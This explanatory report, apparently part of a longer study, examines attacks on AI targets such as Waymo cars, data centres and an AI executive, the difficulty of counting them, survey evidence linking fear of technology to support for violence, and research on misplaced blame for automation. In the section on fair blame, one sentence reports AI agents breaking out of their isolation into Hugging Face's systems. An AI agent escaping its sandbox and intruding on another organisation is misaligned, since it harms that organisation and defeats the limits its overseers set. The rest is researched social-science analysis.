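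People have damaged driverless cars more often than data centres. In February 2024 a crowd celebrating the Lunar New Year in San Francisco's Chinatown smashed the windows of an empty car belonging to Waymo, Google's sister company, and set it on fire. Later that year prosecutors in the city charged a man with slashing the tyres of 17 Waymo cars. In June 2025 people protesting against immigration raids in Los Angeles burned at least five Waymo cars.

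Vandalism of driverless cars is poor evidence of fear of AI unless the vandals say why they did it, even though these cars are the only AI many people can touch. The circumstances suggest other explanations. Crowds also set fire to ordinary cars and buses during celebrations and riots, and a car with nobody in it is an easy target. Some protesters in Los Angeles also suspected that Waymo shared its camera footage with the police.

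People have also targeted data centres for reasons unrelated to AI. During the unrest in Nepal in September 2025, demonstrators set fire to a data centre in Kathmandu and disrupted internet access across the country. The Soufan Center (2025) says it was not an AI facility, but thinks such buildings could become symbolic targets if people blame AI for unemployment. In 2021 a Texan admitted plotting to blow up an Amazon data centre in Virginia to cripple the internet and hurt the federal government.

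### Why nobody has a reliable count

*The Coming Violent Backlash Against AI* (September 2025), by RANE, a company that advises businesses on security risks, described only sporadic plots and a few low-level attacks on AI infrastructure. It forecast more violence in the coming years. Seven of the eleven incidents in the table happened after it was published. This does not by itself confirm the forecast, because the table includes only selected prominent cases, and journalists and researchers looked much harder for anti-AI attacks after April 2026 than before.

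No comprehensive database exists, so Lubrano wants researchers to reclassify existing records. Databases often list even Kaczynski as an environmentalist. Reclassifying old attacks would probably make the recent rise look smaller.

The Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), a think tank in Washington, keeps one of the main lists of terrorist incidents in the United States, the *U.S. Terrorism Incidents Dataset* (2026). It covers attacks, as well as plots that the police disrupted. CSIS acknowledges that deciding what counts as terrorism takes "unavoidable judgment calls". It has also refined its rules over time, so counts from the current version may not match the figures in its earlier studies.

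The count of AI-related attacks depends heavily on judgements about motive. CSIS counts premeditated violence, or the threat of it, by people who want to achieve a political goal by frightening a wider public. The shots at Gibson's home fit this definition if the shooter meant to intimidate other councillors, but not if the shooter only had a grudge against Gibson. The Altman case fits if prosecutors are right about the manifesto, but a researcher who accepted the defence's account of psychosis might leave it out. Researchers cannot classify the Mesa substation case until somebody establishes a motive.

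Other researchers classify attacks differently. *The 2025 Annual Review of Plots and Attacks Across the US* (2026), from the Institute for Strategic Dialogue (ISD), a research organisation, has a separate category for attackers who want revenge on particular people and have no wider political aim. It includes seven incidents, or 9 percent of the 2025 total. A worker who attacked a manager after losing a job to software would probably be placed there too, alongside people with quite different grudges, so a search of the database for attacks on AI would not find the case.

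The opposite mistake is to count violence as an attack on AI because of the social circles of the people involved. Members of a small group that newspapers call the Zizians came out of the Californian AI safety community, and police have linked the group to several killings between 2022 and early 2025. The victims included a landlord and a border guard, and none worked in AI. The killings may matter for other arguments, but they were not attacks on AI companies.

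Statistics on broader categories of terrorism don't show how common attacks on AI targets are. Lubrano quotes figures from Europol, the European Union's police agency, showing that left-wing and anarchist groups carried out or attempted 46 percent of terrorist attacks in Europe in 2023, 26 percent in 2024 and 36 percent in 2025. Many of those attacks had nothing to do with technology. The share can also rise because jihadists attacked less often, even if the number of anarchist attacks stayed the same.

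### When a rise may be chance

In 2025 there was a public dispute over whether a few incidents showed a trend. Byman and McCabe (2025), in *Left-Wing Terrorism and Political Violence in the United States*, analysed 750 attacks and plots since 1994 for CSIS. They found that left-wing incidents had increased over the past decade from very low levels. In the first half of 2025 there were five left-wing incidents and one far-right incident, the first time in more than 30 years that left-wing incidents had outnumbered far-right ones. They stressed that left-wing violence remained far below the historical levels of right-wing and jihadist violence. According to The Week's *Political violence*, a summary of press coverage, they counted 112 deaths from right-wing attacks and 13 from left-wing attacks over the past decade.

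Jensen and Cooter (2025), in *Correctly Assessing U.S. Left-Wing Terrorism and Political Violence*, replied that the study had "fatal analytic flaws" and risked feeding false narratives about political violence. One of their objections was that it drew a trend from too few cases. That objection applies even more strongly to attacks on AI, which are rarer.

If attacks occur independently of one another and at a constant underlying rate throughout the year, the number will still vary from year to year by chance. Statisticians can use one year's count to estimate the range of underlying rates that could easily have produced it. They usually exclude a rate if it would produce a count at least as high as the real one, or one at least as low, less than once in 40 years.

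| Attacks in one year | Underlying yearly rates that fit |
|---|---|
| 0 | 0 to 3.7 |
| 1 | 0.03 to 5.6 |
| 2 | 0.2 to 7.2 |
| 5 | 1.6 to 11.7 |
| 7 | 2.8 to 14.4 |

If a country has one attack on AI in the first year and five in the second, attacks have quintupled, but the underlying rate may not have changed. A constant average of three attacks a year could produce both counts. At that average, about one year in five would have at most one attack, and nearly one in five would have at least five.

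The increase from one attack to five could be due to chance. If the rate did not change, each of the six attacks was equally likely to fall in either year. Of the 64 ways to assign them to the two years, 14 put at least five in the same year, so a split at least this uneven would happen about 22 percent of the time. This doesn't show that the danger stayed the same. Attacks would have to rise from one to eight, or from none to six, to meet the usual 5 percent threshold for statistical significance.

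Real figures have the same problem. ISD counted two incidents in 2024 and seven in 2025 that arose from causes it associates with the left. If the underlying rate had not changed, the same calculation gives an 18 percent chance of a split at least this uneven. Three of the seven were attacks or plots against immigration officers or their facilities, so even a real increase would not be evidence about violence over technology.

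Four incidents in the table at the start of this section come with a statement that names AI or data centres as a reason. One was in 2025 (Meudon) and three were in the first half of 2026 (Berlin, Indianapolis and San Francisco). If the two periods were equally long and attacks were equally likely in each, a split at least this uneven, in either direction, would occur by chance more than half the time. The 2026 period is shorter, which makes the evidence for an increase a little stronger, but four cases are too few to show much.

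Copycat attacks and growth in the number of targets both weaken the calculation. If one attack inspires another, attacks come in clusters and the totals vary more than the coin-tossing model predicts, so a busy year is even weaker evidence of a lasting change. Companies have also built many more data centres since 2023, so the same level of hostility per building would produce more attacks in total.

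Because there have been so few attacks, it makes sense to look for other evidence. *Will AI Concerns Become a New Source of Terrorism?* (McCabe, 2026) considers the record of anti-AI violence together with how new terrorist causes have emerged in the past, an approach that does not depend on whether a given year had three attacks or five. Some changes in the kind of attack are also informative. Before April 2026 there was no well-known case of somebody attacking an AI executive at home, and a single case is enough for a security team to conclude that it can happen.

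### Lawful opposition by comparison

Lawful opposition is much easier to count, because people who oppose a data centre at a planning meeting have no reason to hide. Data Center Watch, a project of the AI security company 10a Labs, tracks local campaigns in the United States. It found 142 groups in 24 states organising against data centres between May 2024 and March 2025. Over that period, by its count, opposition contributed to blocking projects worth $18 billion and delaying others worth $46 billion.

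Data Center Watch estimated that opponents blocked or delayed projects worth $98 billion in the second quarter of 2025, more than in the whole preceding period. It counted 53 active groups in 17 states opposing 30 projects, about two-thirds of which were blocked or delayed.

These figures have weaknesses too. The values are what developers announced, and developers may announce more than they intend to build. A delayed project may go ahead a few months later, and some would have stalled anyway for lack of money or a grid connection. 10a Labs also sells analysis of risks to AI companies, so it has a reason to find them. But even if the true effect were a quarter of what Data Center Watch estimates, it would far exceed anything attackers have achieved against AI in the United States. The Mesa explosion, if it was an attack on a data centre, caused about $148,000 of damage.

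The table lists no attack in the United States over a data centre during the same months of 2025. The only American case it lists with an explicit message about a data centre is the shooting at Gibson's home a year later. The Counter Extremism Project cautions that the Gibson and Altman cases do not by themselves establish a unified movement. The Gibson case was apparently about a data centre in a particular district, while the Altman case, if prosecutors are right, was about the survival of humanity.

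The difference matters for Veilleux-Lepage's theory about closed channels. People who object to a data centre's noise or water use can turn to a planning board, a council election and perhaps a court, and the figures from 2025 suggest that they often win. People who expect advanced AI to kill everyone have no equivalent channel, because if a county refuses a building permit, the company can train the same model in another county or country. If the theory is right, the risk of violence per person should be higher among people who fear extinction than among the neighbours of data centres, even though the neighbours have organised far more visible protests. There is only one alleged attacker in each group, which is too few to test this.

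## Surveys of fear and of support for violence

A single attack of each kind cannot show whether fear of extinction makes people more violent than anger about a data centre does. Surveys can measure both fear and support for violence among thousands of people who have never attacked anyone. Most cover only one of the two, so much of the evidence on how they are related comes from comparing separate surveys.

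### What people fear about AI

In September 2026 Politico polled more than 2,000 American adults about AI. *The Majority of Americans Are Now Terrified of AI* (Landymore, 2026) reports that about two thirds saw at least a "moderate" chance that advanced AI could destroy humanity. Seventeen percent were "almost certain" that it could, and 22 percent thought the risk was very small or absent. Seventy percent of people who voted for Kamala Harris in 2024 saw at least a moderate risk, as did 60 percent of Trump voters.

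These answers are hard to turn into numbers, because one person's "moderate" may mean 5 percent and another's 40 percent. Someone who is almost certain that AI *could* destroy humanity may mean only that it is possible, not that it is likely. Politico published the poll within days of an Anthropic researcher's resignation over the danger and an essay by the company's chief executive, Dario Amodei, calling for a slowdown, so it may have measured fear at a high point. Forty-eight percent agreed that development should pause, which is fewer than saw a danger. Only 26 percent thought that AI leaders' warnings were a marketing stunt.

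Many more polls ask about jobs. A Pew Research Center survey cited by Northeastern University found that 71 percent of Americans expect AI to reduce the number of jobs over the next two decades, up from 64 percent in 2024. In Quinnipiac University's *The Age of Artificial Intelligence* (2026), a national poll released in March, seven in ten respondents thought AI would cut jobs, and the youngest adults were the most pessimistic. These forecasts don't necessarily show fear, since a retired teacher, for example, can expect AI to destroy jobs without being afraid of losing one.

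*The Chapman Survey of American Fears, Wave 11* (Chapman University, 2025) found that 49.2 percent of Americans were afraid or very afraid of AI replacing people in the workforce. About as many feared air pollution (48.3 percent), and far more feared corrupt officials (69.1 percent). Fear of AI replacing workers rose only slightly from 46.8 percent a year earlier, while fear of being unemployed rose from 30.1 to 44.6 percent. Americans seem to have become much more worried about unemployment, but not much more worried about AI as a cause of it.

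Worries about the local effects of data centres are harder to see in national polls, because most respondents do not live near a large one. In a 2025 survey by Heatmap, a climate news site, only 44 percent of Americans said they would welcome a data centre nearby. That question measures willingness to live near one, and a person can object to the noise and the electricity bill while dismissing the idea that AI could cause human extinction.

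General questions about AI do not separate these worries. In a Fox News poll of 1,001 registered voters in April 2026, 64 percent of independents, 61 percent of Democrats and 60 percent of women without a college degree had an unfavourable view of AI. That view could come from any of the three fears, or from annoyance with chatbots.

### Where people worry most

Gallup and Microsoft have surveyed people in 37 countries for a study that will eventually cover 140. Gault (2026) reports in *Americans Fear AI Will Make the World Worse, Love It Anyway* that most people felt good about AI and expected it to improve their country. Negative feelings outweighed positive ones only in the United States, Egypt and Palestine.

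The Netherlands, Canada, Britain, New Zealand, Ireland and Malta also ranked near the top for worry. Gallup calls this pattern the "Paradox of the Worried West", though Pablo Diego-Rosell, a senior scientist at Gallup, had not yet seen results from Germany or France. English is a main or official language in all six countries except the Netherlands, so another possible explanation is that worry spreads through English-language news about American AI companies. Worry in Egypt and Palestine needs a different explanation. Diego-Rosell suggests that where people already live with a lot of stress, it may affect how they feel about AI, but Gallup's data cannot separate that stress from worry about AI itself.

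People who used AI more often generally trusted it more and worried about it less, but Gallup cannot tell whether using AI reduces worry or whether less worried people use it more. Some of the most worried countries are rich ones with many daily users, so a pattern among individuals may not hold across countries. The same caution applies to any comparison between a country's fear of AI and its support for violence.

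### The link between fear of technology and support for violence

One study, in the journal *Terrorism and Political Violence*, asked the same American adults about both and found "a robust association between technological fear and support for political violence." GNET's *Anti-Technology Narratives That May Lead to Violence Spread Online* (2026) quotes this finding as one reason to study how hostile ideas about technology spread on social media.

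Researchers call an association robust when it remains after they change the statistical method, for example by adding age, income or party to the model. A robust association can still be small. Suppose that 2 percent of people who are relaxed about technology support political violence, compared with 4 percent of people who fear technology. The fearful are then twice as likely to support violence, but 96 percent of them do not support it.

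An association also cannot show that fear came first. Someone who already wants to tear down a corrupt system may come to fear technology because the system's owners control it. A third attitude may also produce both the fear and the support for violence. Armaly and Enders (2024), in *Who Supports Political Violence?*, found that the strongest predictors of support for violence were perceived victimhood, authoritarianism, populism and white identity. Someone who believes elites have cheated them has reason to fear machines that rich companies build, and may also approve of attacking elites. Reducing that person's fear of AI would then do little to change their view of violence.

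Prejudice is another possible confounder. The UC Davis Centers for Violence Prevention's *Fear, Loathing, and Support for Political Violence in the United States* reports that racism, antisemitism and five other kinds of hostility are each strongly linked to support for violence and to willingness to commit it. Statisticians can adjust only for the attitudes that a survey measured, and it is not obvious which ones to include. *What Predicts Support for Political Violence?*, which reanalyses studies from 1995 to 2025, begins by stating that the field has no framework for understanding who supports political violence.

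Surveys also need to define fear. Zilinsky and Zeitzoff built a scale of hostility to technology, tested it on two samples of Americans, and divided it into three areas. If only one kind of fear correlates with support for violence, an average across all kinds won't show which one.

Surveying the same people repeatedly would help show whether fear of AI leads to support for violence. *Life events and change in support for political violence* (Wintemute, Robinson and colleagues, 2025) compared people's answers in 2022 and 2023 on 35 measures of their views on violence, and checked whether changes were associated with any of 18 life events. Researchers could check for an association with new fear of AI in the same way. If people became afraid first and more favourable to violence afterwards, that would be much better evidence than a single survey could give, though some other event could still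 have caused both changes.

### Support for violence while fear of AI grew

Support for political violence fell from 2022 to 2023 in the best American survey series, whereas it should have risen in recent years if fear of AI were a powerful cause. *Trends in views of democracy and society and support for political violence* reports that 32.8 percent of respondents in 2022 thought violence usually or always justified to advance at least one of 17 political goals, compared with 25.3 percent in 2023. The share who firmly expected a civil war within a few years fell from 13.7 to 5.7 percent. The researchers were not surprised, because 2022 was an election year and 2023 was not.

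That explanation does not work for 2026, which was also an election year. A UC Davis fact sheet lists a preprint reporting decreased support for political violence in mid-2026. *Support for political violence drops across the board* (Dolan, 2026) reports that willingness to hurt people fell across the ideological spectrum ahead of the midterms, although supporters of Trump's MAGA movement remained the most likely to justify violence. Meanwhile, the share of people who told Pew they expect AI to cut jobs rose by seven points between 2024 and 2026.

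Other polls have had less comforting results. Bennett and Merchant's *New poll shows striking change in Americans’ views on political violence* covers a 2025 poll in which nearly a third of Americans believed that violence may be necessary to set the country on track. PRRI, an institute that polls on religion and politics, has asked a similar question since March 2021, when 15 percent agreed. Agreement peaked at 23 percent in September 2023, a few months after the UC Davis figure had fallen, and then dropped to 18 percent. Part of the difference between the UC Davis and PRRI results must come from the wording. UC Davis asks whether violence is justified for a particular goal, while PRRI asks whether "true American patriots" may have to resort to it, so someone who opposes violence could agree with PRRI's statement as a prediction.

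These trends rule out a large effect but not a small one. In the invented example above, fear of technology raises support for violence from 2 to 4 percent. If another 7 percent of the population became afraid, national support would rise by 7 percent of two points, or 0.14 points. No poll could detect an increase that small, and a calmer election season could easily offset it.

The UC Davis questions also leave out most of the attacks people have carried out over AI. *Party affiliation, political ideology, views on democracy and society*, which uses the 2022 data, counts physical force as violence only if it could hurt somebody. Someone who approves of burning a power cable but not of hurting anybody could truthfully answer that violence is never justified.

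### Anger, and the feeling that nobody listens

Monique Mitchell Turner, who studies communication at Michigan State University, and four colleagues surveyed 1,713 American adults to test when anger goes together with support for violence. The survey ran from five weeks before the November 2024 presidential election to three weeks after it, according to *Political anger fuels support for violence mainly when voters feel ignored* (Dolan, 2026).

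Respondents rated from 0 to 100 how angry and how mad the election season made them. They also said whether they believed that people like them have any say in what the government does and that officials care what they think, a belief political scientists call *external political efficacy*. The survey then measured tolerance for undemocratic practices such as refusing to accept an election result, for harassing or threatening political opponents, and for using violence to express disagreement with the government.

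Among people who felt ignored, support for all three rose steadily with anger. Among people who thought officials listen, moderate anger went with slightly more support, but very intense anger did not go with more. Turner's explanation is that people who trust the system put their anger into voting or campaigning. Support for violence was very low throughout.

This survey is the closest any comes to testing Veilleux-Lepage's claim that people turn to violence when they believe lawful channels are closed, and its result agrees with the claim. But the anger was about an election, and respondents were not asked about AI. Each person answered only once, so the survey, like the study of technological fear, can't establish cause and effect. People who already approve of violence may say that officials ignore them because it makes their position sound reasonable. The effect of feeling shut out may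 also vary from person to person. *Two kinds of political alienation pull support for violence in opposite directions* (Hedrih, 2026) reports on a survey in four European countries in which people who felt that their group was shut out of society tended to support violence more, but their feelings about politics could strengthen or weaken the link.

Most people who fear AI seem to turn to politics. *Public Opinion and The Rise of Digital Minds* (Bullock, Pauketat and colleagues, 2025) used a representative 2023 survey of Americans and found that people who saw more risk in AI were more likely to support slowing its development or banning some systems. Support for such rules was also higher among people who trusted the government and lower among those who trusted AI companies. A frightened person who does not trust the government therefore has less reason to expect a law to help. Turner's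 results suggest paying most attention to such people, especially if they are also angry.

### How careless answers inflate support for violence

Political scientist Sean Westwood and three colleagues argued in 2022, in the *Proceedings of the National Academy of Sciences*, that surveys had greatly overstated American support for political violence. The main reasons they gave were that some respondents click through the questions without reading them and that vague questions let people imagine anything from a shove to a murder.

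Careless answers distort estimates of rare opinions much more than estimates of common ones. Suppose that 1 percent of people support violence, and that 3 percent of respondents answer a yes-or-no question at random. The 97 percent who answer carefully contribute 0.97 points of support, and half of the random answers are "yes", which adds 1.5 points. The survey would show about 2.5 percent support, and about three in five of the apparent supporters would have answered at random. If 66 percent of people are afraid of AI, the same share of random answers would lower the measured figure only to 65.5 percent.

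Careless answers can also create a false trend. If the share of random answers rose from 3 to 5 percent, measured support would rise from 2.5 to about 3.5 percent, which would look like a 40 percent increase even though nobody had changed their mind.

Long lists of questions make the problem worse. A person who answers 17 questions about whether violence is justified, and ticks the wrong box on one question in a hundred, has about a 16 percent chance of appearing to support violence at least once by accident. Counts of people who endorse violence for "at least one" goal are therefore likely to be too high. They are still useful for tracking change if the questions and the quality of the answers stay the same.

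Careless respondents who tick "agree" all the way down the page could create a link between fear and support for violence where none exists. Suppose 97 percent of respondents answer honestly, half of these fear technology, and 1 percent support violence whether they are afraid or not. The remaining 3 percent agree with everything. Measured support for violence will then be almost 7 percent among people who fear technology and 1 percent among people who do not. Adjusting for age or income would not remove this difference. Researchers can detect careless respondents by including questions where agreeing means rejecting violence, or drop people who fail a simple attention check, so those are the first things to look for in any study that reports such a link.

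Vague questions can also make support look too low. Good Authority's *Here’s new evidence on American support for political violence* (2026) describes a February 2024 survey in which Scott Clifford, Lucia Lopez and Lucas Lothamer asked people to name the one person doing the most harm to America. Joe Biden and Donald Trump were each named by 46 percent. The researchers then asked about ten acts against that person, from cursing in their face to killing them. Only about 30 percent of respondents rejected all ten as firmly as the scale allowed. The other 70 percent did not necessarily support violence, because cursing at a politician is legal and some people chose a neutral answer.

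In a follow-up experiment, people were more willing to endorse aggression against the person they had named than against an ordinary member of the other party or an unnamed leader. Inattentive respondents inflated these figures too, though less than they inflated some other measures. The result suggests that people who reject violence over AI in general may be less opposed to violence against a particular chief executive whom they blame for endangering their children. However, nearly everyone in the survey named a president or former president, and it is unclear whether many people hate any AI executive that much.

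### Approving of violence and committing it

Pear analysed the answers of 8,620 adults to the 2022 UC Davis survey, which asked whether violence was justified and whether they would use it themselves. Between a quarter and a half, depending on party, thought violence was usually or always justified for at least one political goal. Fewer than 3 percent were very or completely willing to threaten, injure or kill someone for a political purpose, and fewer than 2 percent thought it very likely that they would shoot someone in a situation where they considered violence justified.

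Even those small figures must greatly overstate how many people act violently, because 2 percent of American adults is more than five million. Some respondents were answering carelessly, some were boasting, and some were imagining a civil war or an invasion rather than ordinary circumstances.

Republicans were more likely than Democrats to call violence justified, partly because of which goals the survey listed, but Pear found no significant difference between the parties in willingness to commit it. Similarly, in Jolley and Paterson's survey about phone masts, belief in the 5G rumour was more strongly correlated with approval of the fires than with willingness to light one. So even if people who fear AI turn out to approve of violence more than others do, they may not be more willing to commit it.

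Far more people fear AI than act violently on that fear. In the Politico poll, 17 percent were almost certain that AI could destroy humanity, which amounts to about 45 million American adults. If one in a hundred of them approved of attacking AI companies, that would be 450,000 people. Prosecutors have so far accused one man of carrying out such an attack because he feared AI would destroy humanity.

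People who approve of violence but would not commit it can still matter, because an attacker's friends and neighbours decide whether to talk to the police, as the Luddites' neighbours and Kaczynski's brother did. Asking people whether they would report a friend who was planning to burn down a data centre might therefore be more useful than asking whether violence is ever justified, although some people would lie in answer to either question.

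## Studies of who gets blamed for harm done by technology

Surveys of fear and anger rarely ask people whom they hold responsible. Someone who loses a job to software might blame the company that made it, the employer who bought it, or an immigrant who had nothing to do with it. Political scientists and psychologists have studied misplaced blame mostly in relation to older forms of automation, and only a few have asked about generative AI.

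### When blame is fair

Whether blame is fair depends on what the accused person decided, what they could have known, and how much the decision contributed to the harm. OpenAI's managers chose how to isolate the agents that broke into Hugging Face, so holding them responsible for the weak isolation is not scapegoating. Blaming people because of their ancestry or religion is entirely unfair, since they would be blamed whatever they had done.

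An executive may reply that a competitor would have released the same product anyway. Even if that is true, every competitor can say it, and accepting it as an excuse would leave nobody responsible for a harm they caused together. It is a better reason to make rules that bind all the companies than to excuse any one of them.

To detect scapegoating, researchers need to know what caused the harm, which is often disputed in ordinary life. They can get around this by studying people whom the blamed group could hardly have harmed, or by inventing a situation in which they choose the cause.

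### Blaming immigrants and trade for automation

In *Misattributed blame* (2022), the political scientist Nicole Wu studied people whom foreign competition could hardly have harmed. She used the 2016 American National Election Studies, a large national survey in which respondents described their jobs in their own words. She matched 2,652 respondents to official occupation codes and assigned each a published estimate, from 0 to 1, of how easily computers could take over their work. Hardly any Americans were thinking about automation at the time. Of 3,650 answers to a question about the country's most important problem, three mentioned automation or technology.

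Workers in jobs that were easier to automate were more hostile to immigration and trade. Adjusted for education, income, party, nationalism and several other factors, Wu's coefficients imply that someone in a fully automatable job had about 58 percent higher odds of wanting tighter limits on immigration than someone in a job with no risk, enough to raise a 50 percent chance to 61 percent. The odds of opposing free trade agreements were about 38 percent higher. Attitudes to companies moving jobs abroad did not clearly differ, perhaps because 70 percent of all respondents wanted the government to discourage it.

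These workers might have had good reason to fear foreign competition, so Wu repeated the analysis with people in sectors that imports barely affect, such as teachers, firefighters and restaurant servers. The link with opposition to trade was about as strong among them. This is good evidence of misplaced blame, because foreign factories can't do these jobs. The test works less well for immigration, since immigrants do compete for restaurant jobs. Wu also measured how exposed people's jobs were, not whether people felt threatened, so a worker could be at risk and dislike free trade for unrelated reasons.

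*Concerns About Automation and Negative Sentiment Toward Immigration* (Monica Gamez-Djokic and Adam Waytz, 2020) reports 12 studies with 31,581 participants in total. Seven used American and European surveys from 1986 to 2017, in which people who thought automation was worse for workers also tended to have more negative attitudes to immigrants. According to the Association for Psychological Science's *Automation Fuels Anti-Immigration Fears. Time to Rethink How We Talk About It?*, this held after adjustment for political ideology and for worries about unions, inflation and jobs moving overseas. The link therefore wasn't just a result of some people worrying about everything to do with work.

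In their last study, Gamez-Djokic and Waytz asked participants to imagine a company that had to cut costs through layoffs, and to decide what percentage of different kinds of workers should go. Some read that the company was restructuring and downsizing departments, while others read that new technology would automate many of the tasks. Participants who read about automation laid off a larger percentage of immigrants. Because the two groups differed only in the story they read, the mention of automation must have caused the difference. The reason may not have been hostility, though. Some participants may have assumed that immigrants do more of the routine work a machine could take over, which would be a stereotype about jobs rather than a wish to punish anybody. The layoffs were also imaginary, so the decisions had no consequences for the participants.

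Votes have real consequences, but they are harder to interpret as blame. Anelli, Colantone and Stanig (2021), in *Individual vulnerability to industrial robot adoption increases support for the radical right*, studied voters in 13 western European countries between 1999 and 2015. Robots may already have pushed a voter out of a better job, so the voter's current job is a poor measure of exposure to robots. The researchers instead used personal characteristics to predict which jobs each voter would probably have had before automation, then combined those predictions with how automatable the jobs were and how fast the country was installing robots.

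More exposed voters were more likely to support the radical right. Bocconi University, where the researchers worked, reports a gap of more than 3 and as much as 6.5 percentage points between the most and least exposed. In an earlier version, *We Were The Robots* (2019), they used the pace of robot adoption in other countries to predict adoption in each country, much as Caprettini and Voth used soil to predict where farmers bought threshing machines. This makes it less likely that some feature of domestic politics explains both robot adoption and the votes.

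The gap remained after they adjusted for hostility to foreigners, so scapegoating immigrants probably explains only part of the vote. The 2019 version also found that exposure to robots made people less satisfied with democracy and less confident that they could influence politics. Veilleux-Lepage's theory about closed channels would predict trouble from such people whether or not they blamed immigrants.

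### Why a machine makes a poor culprit

Baccini, Ciobanu and Pelc argue in *Why Different Economic Shocks Have Different Political Effects* that moving jobs abroad has strong political effects because foreigners visibly gain from it, while automation benefits no identifiable group of outsiders. Wu gives a similar explanation and adds that journalists cover factories moving abroad far more than they cover automation. Politicians therefore find it easier to turn people against imports than against software.

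A general feeling of insecurity can have the same effect without automation. *How Economic Worries Affect Attitudes Towards Migration* (von Deylen, Wengström and Wichardt, 2026) reports a study of about 2,000 Germans in February 2025. Participants who were asked to think about their economic worries became more sceptical about migration than those who had thought about something else. This weakens the claim that automation in particular leads to scapegoating, since rent or inflation might do so too.

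Learning about automation may not stop people from blaming foreigners for job losses. Axios' *Automation, immigration and fear* (2019) describes three experiments in which Baobao Zhang, then a political scientist at MIT, informed people about the threat of automation, but their views on immigration and trade did not change. They also did not become more supportive of policies to prepare workers for new technology, according to the Berkman Klein Center's *No Rage Against Machines* (2019). Either these attitudes do not depend on what people think caused the job losses, or one short message is too weak to change them.

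### Does generative AI lead to the same scapegoating?

Studies of AI exposure and voting disagree. *How does AI occupational exposure impact workers’ political behaviour?*, a preprint, used surveys from 26 European countries and a measure of how much patented AI technology overlaps with each occupation's tasks. People in more exposed jobs were more likely to support the radical right, and in the analysis, blaming migrants and declining trust in politics each explained part of this link. The last survey took place before the release of ChatGPT, so hardly any respondents could have been reacting to a chatbot at work. This kind of analysis also cannot prove the order of events, because people who already dislike migrants may lose trust in mainstream politicians for that reason.

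*The Political Economy of Artificial Intelligence* (2025) found the opposite in Western Europe, where workers more exposed to AI were less likely to support the populist right and more likely to support the mainstream right. The proposed reason is that exposed workers tend to expect AI to make them more productive and better paid. An exposure score does not measure whether AI will help an accountant or replace one, which may be why the two studies disagree.

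In *Linking artificial intelligence job exposure to expectations*, Green, Grant and colleagues (2025) surveyed a representative sample in Great Britain and asked workers directly what they expected from AI. They found that 24 percent of workers expected to lose from it and 10 percent expected to gain. The two groups supported redistribution to a similar degree but differed on immigration. Existing expert scores of AI exposure could not explain this pattern, which is a reason to doubt studies that rely on such scores alone. The difference does not show that expecting to lose from AI changed anyone's views on immigration.

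Generative AI may also be easier to blame than a robot in a distant factory. *Why Artificial Intelligence is not a Salient Issue* (Battiston, Boffa and colleagues, 2026) reports a survey of 11,418 people in the United States, Germany and Italy in late 2024. Of those who had not yet read any political message, 66 percent expected AI to reduce the number of jobs. Those who read a fictitious politician's statement that AI and automation would destroy jobs were 12 percentage points more likely to mention job losses when giving reasons for or against government action, and 7 points more likely to want politicians to act. But the survey gave respondents no chance to blame immigrants instead, because the policies on offer included taxes on robots and limits on big technology companies, and none concerned immigration.

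Some of the resentment may be directed at democracy. In *Perceiving AI as labor replacing reduces democratic legitimacy* (2026), about 1,200 people in Britain and 1,200 in the United States read a description of AI as either replacing or creating jobs. Those who read that it replaces jobs reported a greater loss of trust in democracy and were less willing to take part in political decisions about AI. Because no group read a neutral description, some of the difference may come from the optimistic description. It may also be fair to blame a government that could have prepared for job losses and did not.

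So far, few people who lose a job blame AI. Verasight's *Few people pin job losses directly on AI* reports a summer 2025 poll of 139 Americans who had lost a job in the past year. Seventy-three percent said AI had nothing to do with it, and 13 percent thought it had played a part. The majority may well be right, since employers dismiss people for many reasons. The sample is very small.

Politicians can also deliberately link automation with immigration. *Could AI Become a Substitute for Immigration?* (Magistro, Borwein and colleagues, 2024) describes a proposal by the Parti Québécois, a Quebec political party, to replace immigrant labour with automation. Voters who accepted this proposal would be treating machines as a remedy for immigration rather than blaming them for lost jobs.

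### Scientists of Chinese descent

The US Justice Department started its China Initiative in November 2018 to prosecute economic espionage and the theft of trade secrets for China's benefit. Both crimes did occur, but prosecutors also charged academics with the separate offence of failing to disclose Chinese funding or affiliations on forms.

In December 2021 journalists at *MIT Technology Review* published an analysis of 77 cases, with 148 defendants, from an American campaign against spying for China. About a quarter of the defendants had been convicted, and 88 percent were of Chinese heritage. Neither figure proves bias, because many defendants were abroad, where American courts could not try them, and even a fair campaign would probably charge many people with family ties to China.

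If prosecutors demand equally strong evidence against everybody, cases should fail at roughly the same rate for each ethnic group. The legal scholar Andrew Kim examined a sample of economic espionage cases brought between 1997 and 2015 and found that about one in five defendants of Asian descent was never proven guilty of a serious crime, around twice the rate for others. The sample was small and the cases predate the China Initiative, but the result suggests that investigators accepted weaker evidence against Asian suspects.

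Some prosecutions failed in ways that support this reading. Anming Hu, a nanotechnology researcher at the University of Tennessee, lost his job after his arrest in 2020. At his trial, an FBI agent admitted having wrongly told others that Hu had links to the Chinese military, and a judge acquitted him in September 2021. Prosecutors charged Gang Chen, an engineer at MIT, in January 2021 and dropped the case a year later. The Justice Department ended the China Initiative in February 2022. It said it had found no racial prejudice in the decisions, but conceded that grouping the cases under that name had helped create a harmful perception of bias.

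Yu Xie, a sociologist at Princeton, and four colleagues measured the effect on other scientists. Between December 2021 and March 2022 they surveyed about 1,300 academics of Chinese descent in the United States. Seventy-two percent did not feel safe as researchers, and 42 percent were afraid to conduct research. Sixty-one percent had thought about leaving the country, although 89 percent wanted to contribute to American leadership in science. An advocacy group for Asian American scholars helped distribute the survey, and worried people were probably more likely to answer. Respondents may also have been reacting to violence against Asian Americans during the pandemic. Even so, far more academics were afraid than the small number whom prosecutors charged.

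Espionage is a problem for AI companies. In January 2026 a jury in San Francisco convicted Linwei Ding, a former Google engineer, of economic espionage and of stealing the company's AI trade secrets. It is fair to hold Ding responsible and to vet everyone who has access to valuable model files, but it is unfair to treat other engineers as likely thieves because they were born in China.

It is harder to tell how common that suspicion is inside the laboratories. The *Financial Times* reported in 2024 that Google and OpenAI had tightened their vetting of staff out of concern about Chinese spying. In 2025 Yao Shunyu, a Chinese researcher, wrote that he had left Anthropic for Google DeepMind partly because of Anthropic's public statements about China, though he thought most of his former colleagues would disagree with those statements. A company can criticise a government without suspecting its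 own employees, and one resignation cannot show that Anthropic treated Chinese staff unfairly. Repeating Xie's survey among engineers at AI companies would give much better evidence.

### False accusations of using AI

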